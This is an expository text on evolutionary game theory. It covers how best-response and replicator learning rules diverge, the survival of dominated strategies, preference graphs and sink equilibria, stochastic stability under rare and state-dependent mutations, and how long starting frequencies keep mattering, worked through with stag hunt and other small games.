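With three strategies, the basins can differ even within one population. Golman and Page begin with a game that Haruvy and Stahl used in experiments:

| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| B | 30 | 70 | 20 |
| C | 70 | 25 | 35 |

B and C are each the best reply to themselves, so all B and all C are attractors under both rules. Golman and Page mistakenly give the game's mixed equilibrium as 25% B and 75% C. At that point B and C both earn 32.5, but A would earn 37.5, so it is only a rest point of the replicator equation on an edge of the triangle. The mixed equilibrium is 25% A and 75% B, where A and B both earn 60 and C would earn 36.25.

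Under best response, B wins only from starts where it is already the best reply. If A is the best reply, people switch to A until C, which earns 70 against A, becomes the better reply. B's basin is therefore a triangle covering 12.5% of all starts. Under the replicator equation, the boundary is a curve from the mixed equilibrium to the rest point with 25% B and 75% C, and numerical integration gives B about 20% of starts. The two rules disagree on about 7% of starts. Golman and Page call this region a small sliver, but it makes up more than a third of B's basin under the replicator equation.

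A population that starts with 10% A, 50% B and 40% C lies in the small region where the outcome depends on the learning rule. At these frequencies, A earns 48, B 46 and C 33.5. Best responders switch to A because it earns the most, but once A reaches 63% of the population, C becomes the best response and takes over. Under the replicator equation, B grows almost as fast as A while C shrinks, and B eventually takes over.

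### Rules that almost never agree

Golman and Page then construct a family of games in which the disagreement covers nearly every start as a number N grows:

| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −N | −1/N |
| B | 2 − N³ | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All A and all B are strict equilibria. For N of 2 or more, the only other equilibrium mixes A and C in the ratio 1 to N and is unstable. (Golman and Page place it in the interior, but it lies on an edge.)

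Take N = 5 and a population with 40% A, 30% B and 30% C. A earns −1.16, B earns −48 and C earns 0. Under best response:

1. Everyone who revises takes C, so A and B shrink in proportion to each other.
2. Because there are still four A players for every three B players, A's losses against B outweigh its gains against itself, and its payoff stays negative.
3. B's payoff is 2 − N³ times the share of A. It becomes positive once A falls below 2/N³, or 1.6%. B is then the best reply, and everyone ends up playing B.

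Under the replicator equation, a strategy grows if it earns more than the average, even if it isn't the best:

1. B's heavy losses pull the average down to −14.9. A earns more than that, so it grows alongside C, while B collapses.
2. Once B has almost vanished, A earns more than C, and everyone ends up playing A.

The proof covers every starting point at which A and B each have a share above 1/N, for any N above 2. These make up (1 − 2/N)² of the triangle of possible starting points, which is 36% for N = 5 and 96% for N = 100. But at N = 100 one payoff is about minus a million, and Golman and Page concede that such games are unlikely to occur in the real world.

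Their four-strategy version of the stag hunt is easier to interpret. Predators gain only by exploiting prey, the people who have tried and failed to cooperate.

| | against hare | against stag | against predator | against prey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hare | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Stag | 1 | N + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Predator | 0 | 0 | 0 | N² |
| Prey | 0 | 0 | −N² | 0 |

Suppose N = 10 and each strategy starts with 25%. Predators earn 25, prey lose 25, stag hunters earn 3.5 and hare hunters earn 2. Under best response, players switch to predator until each of the other strategies has fallen to 2%. Predators and hare hunters then both earn 2, while stag hunters earn 1.2, and everyone switches to hare. Under the replicator equation, the predators' gains and the prey's losses cancel out, so the average payoff is 1.375. Stag hunters earn more than that and take over. As N grows, the share of starting points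 from which the two rules lead to the same outcome tends to zero.

Prey is strictly dominated because hare always earns more, and predator becomes dominated once prey is removed. Deleting both strategies before comparing learning rules would leave a two-strategy stag hunt, in which changing the rule does not change the outcome from any start.

Golman and Page also prove a necessary condition for the two rules to disagree at almost every start. Suppose a strategy earns more than the average near the state in which everyone uses it, and that this holds throughout the same neighbourhood in every game of a family. If the share of starts that lead to this strategy under both rules falls to zero, then the share at which it is the best reply must also fall to zero. This is because best response leads straight to the strategy from any start at which it is the best reply, and the replicator equation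 also leads to it from those starts that lie in the neighbourhood. The same condition applies to two broader classes of rules, one in which every strategy that earns more than the average grows and one in which people abandon strategies whose payoffs are below some percentile.

You can also use the argument to check a single game. If a strategy is the best reply whenever its share is above some level, both learning rules lead to it from any starting share above that level. In the Haruvy–Stahl game, that level is 75% for B and 87.5% for C.

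### Strategies that imitation cannot bring back

An earlier section showed that strictly dominated strategies die out under the replicator equation if the strategies dominating them are present. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2010), in *Survival of Dominated Strategies under Evolutionary Dynamics*, prove that this can fail for any rule with four properties:

- The frequencies change continuously with payoffs and with the population state.
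- Whenever the frequencies are changing, growth is positively correlated with payoff.
- The population rests only at Nash equilibria, where nobody could gain by switching.
- If the population is not at a Nash equilibrium and an unused strategy is the best reply, some people start using it.

Pure imitation lacks the last two properties, and exact best response lacks the first. For every rule with all four, there is a game in which a strictly dominated strategy's share stays above some fixed positive level from most starting frequencies. The exceptions can be made as small a share of starting frequencies as one likes, though the game may depend on that share.

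The construction starts from rock-paper-scissors for two such rules. Under the Brown–von Neumann–Nash rule, people switch to strategies that earn more than the population average, while under the Smith rule they switch to strategies that earn more than their current one.

1. Make a loss cost more than a win earns. Both rules then lead to a permanent cycle.
2. Add Twin, an exact copy of scissors. Revisers treat the two alike, so their shares become equal.
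3. Lower Twin's payoff by a small amount d in every match. Scissors now strictly dominates Twin, but the cycle moves only slightly, and Twin's share still exceeds one sixth again and again.

The penalty d does not have to be tiny. Hofbauer and Sandholm computed how large it can be while Twin keeps returning to a given share of the population, using payoffs of 1 for a win, −2 for a loss and 0 for a tie.

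| Share that Twin keeps reaching | Brown–von Neumann–Nash rule | Smith rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | d up to 0.14 | d up to 0.31 |
| 5% | d up to 0.19 | d up to 0.47 |
| 1% | d up to 0.22 | d up to 0.66 |

Twin does better under the Smith rule because paper and rock players who are doing badly can switch to any strategy with a higher payoff than their own, and Twin's is often higher.

The example also shows how a change of rule can remove dependence on the start. When Twin is an exact copy of scissors, the replicator equation keeps the ratio of scissors to Twin players at its starting value. Hofbauer and Sandholm replaced one tenth of the replicator rule with the Smith rule, and almost every start then led to one cycle with equal shares of scissors and Twin. Twin still survived when they made it slightly worse than scissors.

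If a path converges under such a rule, it converges to a Nash equilibrium, where nobody uses a dominated strategy, so dominated strategies can survive in this way only if the frequencies keep changing. *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* (2022) shows that they can also survive under imitation based on payoff comparisons. If the rule also favours strategies for being rare or common, dominated strategies can survive even in games with two strategies, so the proof at the start of this section does not cover such rules.

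### A check that needs only the order of the payoffs

The preference graph of a game shows which changes of strategy each player would like to make. It has one node for every combination of the players' strategies, and an arrow between any two combinations that differ in only one player's strategy. The arrow points to the combination that this player prefers, or both ways if the two are tied. In the two-player stag hunt, an arrow leads from stag–hare to hare–hare, because the stag hunter would get 3 instead of 0 by switching. Another leads from stag–hare to stag–stag, because the hare hunter would get 4 instead of 3. No arrow leaves hare–hare or stag–stag.

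A sink component is a strongly connected component that no arrow leaves, so the method used earlier for closed classes finds it. These components are the sink equilibria of Hakim and colleagues. Biggar and Shames (2025), in *Preference graphs*, review the uses of the graph and note that the time needed to find the components is proportional to the number of nodes and arrows. Only each player's ranking of strategies matters, so measurement errors that keep the payoffs in the right order don't change the answer.

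Biggar and Shames advise against keeping only the arrows to best replies, because this can create extra sink components. In one zero-sum game, the full graph has a single sink component, consisting of one combination, but the reduced graph has a second, a cycle of four combinations. Under fictitious play, where players reply to the average of their opponents' past moves, play still converges to the single combination.

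The results below on how sink components relate to attractors are for the replicator equation with a separate population for each player. Biggar and Shames (2022), in *The Replicator Dynamic, Chain Components and the Response Graph*, proved that every attractor contains at least one sink component, so there cannot be more separate attractors than sink components. They conjectured that attractors and sink components correspond one to one.

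Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025), in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*, disproved this. They constructed games, with two players and with more, that have two sink components but only one attractor. In the three-player game, one component contains a combination a, the other contains b, and no path of arrows leads from a to b. All three players must switch to get from a to b, and no player gains by switching alone at the points where a path would have to pass. But populations can mix strategies. If all three populations use their strategy from b with the same probability w, then

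dw/dt = w(1 − w)(2w − 1)².

This is never negative, so a small push away from a sends the populations to w = 1/2, and another small push sends them on to b. Any attractor that contains a must therefore also contain b.

The correspondence between sink components and attractors also fails in a weaker way. Biggar and Shames conjectured that each attractor is exactly the set made up of a sink component and the mixtures that use only combinations in it. This is false whenever the component has a local source, because paths then leave the set. A local source is a point in the set from which, in some smaller version of the game, every player gains by switching to any strategy not yet in use.

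For several kinds of sink component, the exact correspondence does hold:

- A strict equilibrium is always an attractor, as explained earlier.
- If a component consists of all the combinations of some subset of each player's strategies, and no others, these combinations and their mixtures form an attractor.
- If a component is a single cycle, it is an attractor, as Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, proved.
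- For other components in two-player games, there is a test that uses the sizes of the payoffs. Find each pair of strategies for each player for which exactly three of the four combinations belong to the component. From the combination opposite the missing one, add up what each player would gain by switching alone. If the total is never positive, the component and its mixtures form an attractor.

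Different starts can lead to different outcomes even when the graph has a single sink component. Matching pennies, where one player wants to match and the other to mismatch, has only one, but its paths are closed orbits that depend on the start. Some sets that many starts lead to also don't appear as sink components in the graph. In the three-state signalling game, a positive share of starts leads to partial pooling, which is neither an attractor nor a sink component.

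Some of these results hold for many learning rules. *What preferences can—and cannot—predict in multi-agent online learning* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) studies rules, including the replicator equation, under which players add up each strategy's past payoffs and favour the highest totals, with a penalty that spreads their choices. If no payoffs tie, a set made up of every combination of some of each player's strategies is stable, together with its mixtures, under each of these rules exactly when no arrow leaves it. For sets of other shapes, the payoffs can matter. In one three-player game from the paper, no arrow leaves a certain set, yet paths starting near the set and its mixtures drift away under every rule in the family. The paper also gives four games with the same graph, differing in a single payoff, whose paths lead to different mixtures.

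Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026) prove that a repeating sequence of play is stable under replicator dynamics exactly when it is stable under best-response dynamics.

Stability under both rules doesn't determine which starting frequencies lead to which outcome. Golman and Page's three-strategy game has the same preference graph for every N of 2 or more, with all A and all B as its two sink components. The graph correctly shows that the start matters under either rule, but as N grows, the two rules lead to opposite outcomes from almost every start.

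The graph can also miss an attractor when both players come from one population. In Zeeman's game, described earlier, every path of arrows leads to both players choosing A, so with separate populations there is only one attractor. But within a single population, 64% of starting frequencies lead to the even mixture. With separate populations, that mixture is unstable because small differences between the two populations grow.

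## Adding rare mutations and finding which outcome they favour

A different learning rule can move the boundary between two basins, but it usually leaves both outcomes possible. Mutation that connects all the strategies, however, leaves a single closed class, as an earlier section explained, so the long-run outcome formally no longer depends on the starting frequencies.

When mutations are rare, the population spends almost all its time in the closed classes of the model without mutation, and it moves between them only when enough mutations happen close together. As the mutation rate ε goes to zero, the share of time spent in some of these classes also goes to zero. The states that keep a positive share are called stochastically stable.

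### Counting mutations in the stag hunt

In the earlier example, 20 hunters all revise at once by best response, and each then does the opposite with a small probability, now called ε. Without these slips, the closed classes are all hare and all stag.

It takes five slips in the same round to move the population from all stag to all hare. If only four hunters slip, 16 still hunt stag, so everyone has at least 15 stag hunters among their 19 partners and all return to stag. If five slip, the 15 who still hunt stag each meet only 14 other stag hunters and switch to hare, while the five who slipped meet 15 and switch back to stag. With only five stag hunters left, everyone hunts hare in the next round. Moving the population from all hare to all stag takes 16 slips, as noted earlier.

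There are 15,504 ways to pick five hunters out of 20 and 4,845 ways to pick 16. For small ε, the population therefore leaves all stag with probability about 15,504ε⁵ per round and all hare with probability about 4,845ε¹⁶. Sandholm (1998), in *History Independent Prediction in Evolutionary Game Theory*, shows that with two such outcomes, the long-run shares of time depend only on the ratio of these probabilities. The population spends about 0.31ε¹¹ times as long at all stag as at all hare, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁴ times as long if ε is 0.001. This ratio goes to zero as ε does, so only all hare is stochastically stable.

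Counting mutations is enough because the exponents determine the result, not the factors 15,504 and 4,845. The counts depend slightly on the revision rule. If one randomly chosen hunter revises at a time, 15 slips are enough to leave the all-hare state, because the next to revise may be a hare hunter, who would then join the 15 stag hunters.

Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, proved a general theorem of this kind, and Kandori, Mailath and Rob published a similar analysis that year. In two-strategy coordination games, their models select the risk-dominant strategy, the one that earns more against a population split evenly between the two. Here that is hare, which earns 3 against such a population while stag earns 2. The risk-dominant strategy always has the larger basin, so it takes more mutations to leave than the other strategy's basin.

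### Trees for three or more outcomes

With three or more former classes, the population may reach one class through another, so comparing them in pairs isn't enough. Young's method has four steps.

1. Find the closed classes of the model without mutation.
2. For every ordered pair of classes, find the smallest number of mutations that can take the population from one to the other. This is the resistance of the move. More generally, a move whose probability shrinks like εʳ has resistance r.
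3. For each class, consider every tree that leads into it. A tree has one arrow out of each other class, arranged so that following the arrows from anywhere ends at the chosen class. Add up the resistances of its arrows.
4. The smallest total is the stochastic potential of the class. The stochastically stable states are the ones in the classes with the lowest potential.

For example, suppose 20 players play the following game. As before, everyone first chooses the best response to the other 19, and each player then switches to another strategy chosen at random with probability ε.

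| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0 | −20 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Each strategy is the best reply to itself, and the three uniform populations are the only closed classes without mutation. These are the resistances:

| From | To all A | To all B | To all C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All A | – | 6 | 12 |
| All B | 3 | – | 7 |
| All C | 12 | 9 | – |

Moving a population to a new strategy can take fewer mutants if they play a third strategy. If six players in an all-A population mutate to C, each remaining A player faces 13 A and 6 C players. Playing A would earn −3 in total, C would earn 12 and B would earn 39. The mutants also do best with B, so everyone plays B in the next round. If the mutants all played B instead, it would take 18 of them to move the population from A to B.

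Each class has three trees leading into it. The tree into all A that needs the fewest mutations goes from C to B and from B to A, and needs 9 + 3 = 12. The minimum for all C is 6 + 7 = 13, going from A to B and from B to C. For all B, the minimum is 6 + 9 = 15. All A is therefore the only stochastically stable state, although all C is harder to leave (nine mutations, compared with six). A population that leaves all A usually reaches all B, where it is far more likely to return to all A, which takes three mutations, than to go on to all C, which takes seven.

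The method works because the long-run weight of a class is proportional to a sum over all the trees that lead into it, where each tree contributes the product of the probabilities of its moves. For small ε, the tree with the lowest power of ε dominates the sum. Here the sums for A, C and B shrink like ε¹², ε¹³ and ε¹⁵, so relative to A, the weight of C vanishes like ε and that of B like ε³.

With M classes, there are Mᴹ⁻² trees into each one, which is 16 for four classes and 100 million for ten. Standard algorithms for what graph theorists call optimal branchings find the minimum-weight tree without listing every tree.

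In some models, rare mutations favour the class that is hardest to leave. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) describes a learning process in which the resistance of a move depends only on the class being left. Every tree into a given class then has the same total resistance, which is the sum of the resistances of leaving all the other classes. This total is lowest for the class with the highest resistance to leaving. For coordination games with payoff-dependent mistakes, *Positive feedback in coordination games* (2017) gives two conditions, either of which guarantees that the state hardest to leave is stable. Some such condition is needed, because in the three-strategy game the class that is hardest to leave isn't stable.

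### Ellison's radius and coradius

Ellison (2000) offers a test that often works without the trees. Norman (2003) defines its terms in *Step-by-Step Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*. The radius of a class or group of classes is the smallest number of mutations that can take the population out of its basin. The coradius is the number of mutations needed to reach it from the worst starting state. If the radius is larger than the coradius, every stochastically stable state lies in that class or group. In the 20-player stag hunt, all hare has a radius of 16 and a coradius of 5, so it passes the test.

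A modified coradius makes the test stronger. When a route passes through intermediate classes, one subtracts the radius of each from the number of slips the route needs. For example, in the two villages of ten, hunters revise one at a time and need eight stag-hunting neighbours out of ten to hunt stag. From all stag, three slips in one village can turn that village to hare. The other village then needs only two slips, because every hunter there has a partner in the first village who hunts hare.

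This route takes five mutations in all. (With good timing, four are enough, so the ordinary coradius of all hare is 4.) The state with one village on each convention has a radius of 2, so the modified coradius of all hare is 5 − 2 = 3. We subtract the radius because the population can rest at this halfway state. Waiting for three simultaneous mutations takes much longer than waiting for the two that follow, so the second step adds almost nothing to the total wait. All hare passes the test easily, since its radius in this model is 8.

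Ellison also uses the test to show that a strategy wins in any such game if it is ½-dominant, meaning the best reply whenever at least half the population plays it. About half the population or more must mutate to move play away from such a strategy, while about half or fewer must mutate to move play to it.

In the three-strategy game, no strategy is ½-dominant, and the test leaves the answer open:

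| Class or group | Radius | Modified coradius |
|---|---|---|
| All A | 6 | 9 |
| All B | 3 | 9 |
| All C | 9 | 10 |
| A and B | 7 | 9 |
| B and C | 3 | 6 |
| A and C | 6 | 3 |

Only the group of A and C passes. The test therefore rules out all B but does not distinguish between all A and all C, whereas the tree method selects all A. The test gives a sufficient condition, so a class that fails it may still be stable. Rozen (2008), in *A ‘Dual’-Improved Shortcut to the Long Run*, notes that Ellison's test may identify no class at all, or only a larger set that contains the stable ones, and derives an improved version from the theory of optimal branchings.

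### A small chain for imitation

Under imitation, a single mutant can sometimes take over the whole population. Every move between uniform populations then has a resistance of 1, so all the trees have the same total resistance and counting mutations cannot show which outcome is favoured. *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations* (Fudenberg and Imhof, 2006) gives a simpler method for this case, which also finds the exact share of time the population spends in each uniform state.

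When mutations are rare, the long-run outcome can be calculated from a small Markov chain whose only states are the uniform populations, one for each strategy. The probability of moving from all i to all j is the probability that a j mutant appears among i players multiplied by its fixation probability. The remaining probability in each row is the probability of staying in the same state. If this chain has a unique stationary distribution, that distribution is the limit of the full model's long-run shares as the mutation rate goes to zero. States with three or more strategies present don't affect the result, because a second mutant almost never appears before the first has fixed or died out.

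For the 20 stag hunters who copy one another, the earlier takeover probabilities (2 × 10⁻¹¹ for a lone stag hunter and 2.8% for a lone hare hunter) imply that with equal mutation rates the population spends about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its time at all stag. With a selection strength of 0.1 instead of 1, this share is 11%. Both states are technically stochastically stable, but that label doesn't show how much time the population spends in each, so a paper that uses this method should report the shares.

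Fudenberg and Imhof also work through a game with three strategies, each the best reply to itself, under the Moran process:

| | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 | Strategy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 players, equal mutation rates | 71.6% | 6.1% | 22.3% |
| 50 players, equal mutation rates | 8.2% | 0.0% | 91.8% |
| 10 players, strategy 2 mutates 100 times less often | 10.1% | 86.7% | 3.2% |
| 50 players, strategy 2 mutates 100 times less often | 8.2% | 0.4% | 91.4% |

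With 10 players, a hundredfold difference in mutation rates makes the least common outcome the most common. In the stag hunt with best response, such a difference would not affect the outcome in the limit, because the exponents would still be 5 and 16.

The method requires mutations to be so rare that each mutant's descendants take over or die out before the next mutant appears. The 20-player stag hunt easily meets this condition, since a successful takeover lasts 222 updates on average, but the 100 foragers need about 6 × 10¹² updates to leave the even mixture of patches. At any plausible mutation rate, new mutants arrive long before that, so the small chain describes the population badly.

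### When the small chain is reducible

The small chain can be reducible and still give an answer if it has only one closed class. Kehagias's ten-state chain, in which three players copy whoever has the highest payoff, is an example. A lone defector always takes over a population of unconditional cooperators but cannot take over a population of tit-for-tat players. Unconditional cooperators and tit-for-tat players replace one another 40% of the time. No single mutant can spread among defectors. The small chain therefore leads from both unconditional cooperation and tit for tat to defection and never back, so with rare mutation between all the strategies, the population spends nearly all its time defecting.

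If the small chain has several closed classes, it has many stationary distributions and the method fails. This can happen for two reasons, which have opposite implications for whether the long-run outcome depends on the starting frequencies.

The mutations may not connect all the strategies, as when nobody mutates to or from defection. The start then matters for ever.

In other cases, a single mutation is not enough to leave any uniform population. Suppose stag and hare hunters copy only people who earn more than they do. A lone stag hunter earns 0, and a lone hare hunter earns 3 while the others average 3.79, so neither can spread and the small chain never moves. The full model with mutation still has one closed class. It takes 5 mutations to leave all stag and 16 to leave all hare, so rare mutations favour all hare. Fudenberg and Imhof point out that the models of Young and of Kandori,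 Mailath and Rob are of this type.

*Comment on “Imitation processes with small mutations”* (McAvoy, 2015) extends the theorem to models that are not irreducible but still have a unique stationary distribution under rare mutation. The extension would cover a population in which players who don't defect sometimes switch to defection by accident, but defectors never change.

### Mutation rates that differ between states

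The counting so far assumes that mutation is about equally likely in every state, and the main objection to stochastic stability concerns this assumption. In *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, Bergin and Lipman (1996) argue that if mutations represent experiments, people should experiment less when they are doing well.

In their example, two players who choose strategy 1 get 8 each, and two who choose strategy 2 get 6 each. Someone who plays 1 against 2 gets 0, and the opponent gets 4. Strategy 2 has the larger basin, with 60% of the population states, so equal mutation rates favour it. If the mutation rate is instead ε in the basin of strategy 2 and εᵃ in the basin of strategy 1, then in a large population strategy 1 wins when a is above 3/2, because its smaller basin is then harder to leave.

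The same change works in the stag hunt. If hunters make mistakes at rate εᵃ when stag is the best reply and at rate ε otherwise, the resistance is 5a for leaving all stag and 16 for leaving all hare. All stag is then the stable state if a is above 3.2.

Bergin and Lipman prove a much more general result. For any stationary distribution of any finite model without mutation, some choice of mutation rates that all go to zero makes the long-run shares of time approach that distribution. These stationary distributions include every way of dividing the time among the closed classes. The theorem allows almost any mechanism of mutation, provided that the transition probabilities change continuously with the rates, the population can get from any state to any other when all the rates are positive, and moves out of a state depend on that state's own rate.

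With two classes, the time spent at all stag relative to all hare equals the chance of leaving all hare divided by the chance of leaving all stag, and adjusting the slip rate among stag hunters can give this ratio any value. For more classes, Bergin and Lipman use a fixed-point argument to show that some choice of mutation rates produces any given distribution of long-run shares.

Adding small mutations doesn't by itself single out an outcome. Which outcome is selected depends on how mutation rates are assumed to compare across states, so a claim that an outcome is stochastically stable needs a justification for that assumption.

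### Which mistakes are plausible?

Bergin and Lipman note that their objection holds only if the mutation rates in different states go to zero at different speeds. If the rate in each state is a fixed multiple of a common ε, the mutation counts and the stable states stay the same. At a finite mutation rate, the difference needed can be very large. If hare hunters mutate once in 1,000 rounds, stag hunters would have to mutate about once in five billion for the population to spend equal time at all stag and all hare.

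Most replies explain why people make mistakes instead of choosing the rates arbitrarily. Under the logit rule, people make a mistake less often the more payoff they would lose by it. The resistance of a move is then the total payoff that the players give up, which *The price of anarchy and stability in general noisy best-response dynamics* (2015) calls waste and uses to define the radius and coradius. Suppose one stag hunt player revises at a time. The first hunter to leave all stag gives up 1, the next gives up 0.79, and the five who must make mistakes give up 2.9 in total. The 15 who must make mistakes to leave all hare give up 22.9. The resistance to leaving all hare is therefore about 8 times the resistance to leaving all stag, compared with 3 times when all mistakes are equally likely, so the logit rule favours hare hunting even more strongly.

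Suppose contented people experiment less, with their rate of experimentation falling exponentially as their current payoff rises. A stag hunter's rate is then the hare hunter's rate to the power 4/3, well short of the 3.2 needed to favour stag. In Bergin and Lipman's example, the exponent is 8/6, or about 1.33, which is also below the 3/2 needed there. Lower experimentation at high payoffs does push towards the better outcome, but reversing the result requires a steeper relationship than this one.

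Norman lists several models in which mistakes have an economic reason and the risk-dominant outcome is still selected under certain conditions. The most general result on the list, Blume's from 1999, covers a large class of noise processes that satisfy a symmetry condition. Roughly, the odds of a mistake may depend on how much payoff it loses but not on which strategy is better. These results concern games with two strategies, and for larger games one has to redo the calculation for each kind of mistake.

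When mutation rates vary between states, the number of mutations no longer measures how unlikely a route is. Norman therefore gives each one-step move a length of −log p, where p is its probability. The most probable route between two classes is then the shortest path, which Dijkstra's algorithm can find. Norman also restates Ellison's test in terms of these probabilities.

### Other kinds of randomness

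Random changes other than mistakes can favour a different outcome from the one mistakes favour. Sandholm's survey compares three types of model that predict a single outcome from all starting frequencies. In two of them, players occasionally make mistakes. They play random partners in one and neighbours on a network in the other, and both types usually select the risk-dominant strategy.

In the third type, players exchange messages before they play and drift between strategies that do equally well. Suppose everyone hunts hare whatever the message. Drift may eventually leave one message unused. A hunter can then send it and hunt stag only with others who send it too, and earns as much as before while nobody else sends it. Once a second hunter adopts the same strategy, the two earn 4 from each other, so the strategy spreads until everyone hunts stag. Drift can't undo this, because a switch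 that lowered anyone's payoff would not be between equally good strategies.

Small changes to the options can have a similar effect. Sandholm describes a model in which players interact with their neighbours and can use both conventions at a fixed cost. In a game where two players get 5 each if they both use one convention, 2 each if they both use the other, and 4 and 0 if they differ, the convention worth 2 is risk-dominant. But if using both costs less than ½, the only stable long-run outcome is the convention worth 5.

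Sandholm finds only the neighbour models' predictions credible, because in the other two types of model the time a population takes to leave the wrong convention grows exponentially with its size.

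## Estimating how long the starting frequencies go on mattering

If mutation connects all the strategies, the starting frequencies eventually stop mattering, but this can take longer than the population exists. Suppose a model has two outcomes, and in each round a population moves from the first to the second with probability p and back with probability q. If two populations start at different outcomes, their chances of being at the first outcome differ by (1 − p − q)ᵗ after t rounds. If p and q add up to one in a million, the difference is still about 99 percentage points after 10,000 rounds, even though the chain has only one closed class.

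The larger of p and q mostly determines how fast this difference shrinks. The shorter of the two waiting times therefore determines how long the starting frequencies matter, and the longer one determines how long the population stays at the favoured outcome.

### Waiting times in the stag hunt

Suppose again that 20 hunters all revise at once by best response, and that each then slips, doing the opposite, with a small probability. As the previous section showed, the population leaves all stag when at least five hunters slip in the same round, and leaves all hare when at least 16 do. At a slip rate of 1%, these events have probabilities of 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ and 4.7 × 10⁻²⁹ per round, so the average waits are about 700,000 rounds and 2 × 10²⁸ rounds.

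| Slip rate | Rounds to leave all stag | Rounds to leave all hare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6.5 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁴⁴ |
| 1% | 730,000 | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| 5% | 390 | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| 10% | 23 | 3 × 10¹² |

At 1%, leaving all hare takes about 3 × 10²² times as long as leaving all stag. A population at all stag stays there for about 730,000 rounds on average, or 2,000 years if the hunters revise once a day. About 87% of such populations are still there after 100,000 rounds, and 37% after 730,000.

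The wait is much longer in larger populations. With 24 hunters, six must slip at once, and at a 1% slip rate the wait rises from 730,000 rounds to 8.7 million. With 40 hunters it is 1.6 × 10¹¹ rounds, and with 100 it is 8 × 10²⁶.

### Large populations follow the deterministic path and then stay

Benaïm and Weibull (2003), in *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games*, prove that this pattern holds for a wide class of models. In these models, one person at a time revises their strategy, and time is scaled so that how often each person revises doesn't depend on the population size N. The probability of each switch depends only on the current frequencies and changes smoothly with them. The proof has three steps.

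1. Over any fixed period, the chance that some frequency ever strays from the deterministic path by δ or more is at most 2m·exp(−cδ²N), for large enough N. Here m is the number of frequencies that can vary independently, and c is a positive constant that gets smaller as the period gets longer.
2. If the deterministic path enters a basin of attraction, it comes close to the attractor within a finite time. By the first step, a large random population almost certainly does the same.
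3. Near the attractor, the pull back towards it cancels small deviations before they can add up. To escape, the population has to make a large deviation within a single unit of time. The chance that it has escaped by time t is therefore at most 2m(t + 1)e^(−γN), and the expected stay is at least e^(γN)/(4m) − 1. The constant γ is positive and does not depend on N.

For example, when hunters copy one another, a start of 80% stag leads to all stag more reliably as the population grows, as the earlier table showed. If mutation then produces a single hare hunter, the chance that hunter's strategy takes over is 2.8% among 20 hunters but only about 1 in 1.8 million among 100. With equally frequent mutation, the larger population stays at all stag for about 10,000 times as many revisions per hunter.

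The theorem doesn't give the size of γ, so you still have to calculate the wait for a particular model. It also doesn't quite cover exact best response, because the choice jumps at the threshold, but the stag hunt figures above show the same exponential growth.

A population's long stay near a state doesn't prove that the state is an attractor. Benaïm and Weibull show that a large population can remain near an unstable rest point for a long time if it starts exactly there, but soon leaves if it starts slightly away from it. *Stochastic Evolutionary Stability under Random Payoffs* (2026) finds that when payoffs vary at random from one generation to the next, a strategy that is unstable against a mutant can likewise remain almost universal for so long that a finite series of observations may not reveal the instability.

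### Four time spans

Binmore and Samuelson (1994), in *Muddling Through*, divide the life of such a model into four spans:

- In the short run, the population has had little chance to move away from its starting frequencies.
- In the medium run, it begins to respond to payoffs.
- In the long run, it may settle at an equilibrium, and the starting frequencies determine which one.
- In the ultralong run, random shocks repeatedly carry it from one equilibrium to another, and it visits each with a definite frequency.

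Binmore and Samuelson argue that one can neglect history only in the ultralong run. For the 20 copying hunters, 15 of whom start by hunting stag, the long run begins after about 131 updates, as calculated earlier. The ultralong run requires mutation, and it begins only after a typical population has had time to leave the state where everyone hunts stag.

Kandori, Mailath and Rob use "long-run equilibrium" for what Binmore and Samuelson call an ultralong-run equilibrium. The order in which an analysis takes its limits shows which is meant. If time goes to infinity first, with the population size fixed, the result describes the ultralong run. If the population size goes to infinity first, the random shocks disappear and the result describes the long run, in which the starting frequencies still matter.

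With three or more strategies, some differences in starting frequencies can stop mattering much sooner than others. In the game with strategies A, B and C from the previous section, with 20 players and a mutation rate of 1%, a population that starts at all B needs only three mutants playing A to move to all A, which takes about 7,500 rounds on average. A population that starts at all C needs nine mutations to leave and stays there for more than 10¹⁴ rounds. After a million rounds, the outcome therefore still depends heavily on whether the population began at C, but hardly at all on whether it began at A or B.

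*Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games* (2026) describes another case with two speeds, in a game whose strategies lie along a line with the Nash equilibrium at one point. If two strategies lie on the same side of that point, one of them disappears in a time proportional to the population scale K, whereas two strategies on opposite sides coexist for a time that grows like eᴷ. Three strategies therefore soon become two, which then coexist for a very long time.

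### What shortens the wait

The waits in the stag hunt are long because best responders immediately undo each slip, so several slips must happen together. The wait is much shorter when a single slip can spread.

**Noisy learning.** In Binmore and Samuelson's model, people who review their strategy compare their recent payoff, plus a random shock, with a fixed aspiration level. If the total falls short, they copy a randomly chosen member of the population. They sometimes drop the better strategy, so the population can drift out of a basin even when payoffs favor staying, and mutation only has to reintroduce the missing strategy. In an example with 100 people, a mutation rate of 0.001 and a convention that takes over once 33 opponents follow it, the expected wait for the population to switch to that convention is about 300,000 periods, compared with about 10⁷² under best response.

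The copying hunters behave the same way. If one revision in 1,000 is a mutation, a population of 20 takes about 36,000 revisions, or 1,800 per hunter, to leave the state where everyone hunts stag. With the same slip rate, the 20 best responders take 65 billion rounds. Halving the rate doubles the wait for the copiers but multiplies it by about 32 for the best responders.

Noisy learning can also change which outcome the ultralong run favours. Under best response, a population crosses a basin in a single jump, so only the basin's width matters, but under noisy learning it has to leave step by step, so the strength of the pull back into the basin matters too. Binmore and Samuelson find that their model sometimes selects the equilibrium with the higher payoff where best response with mutation selects the risk-dominant one.

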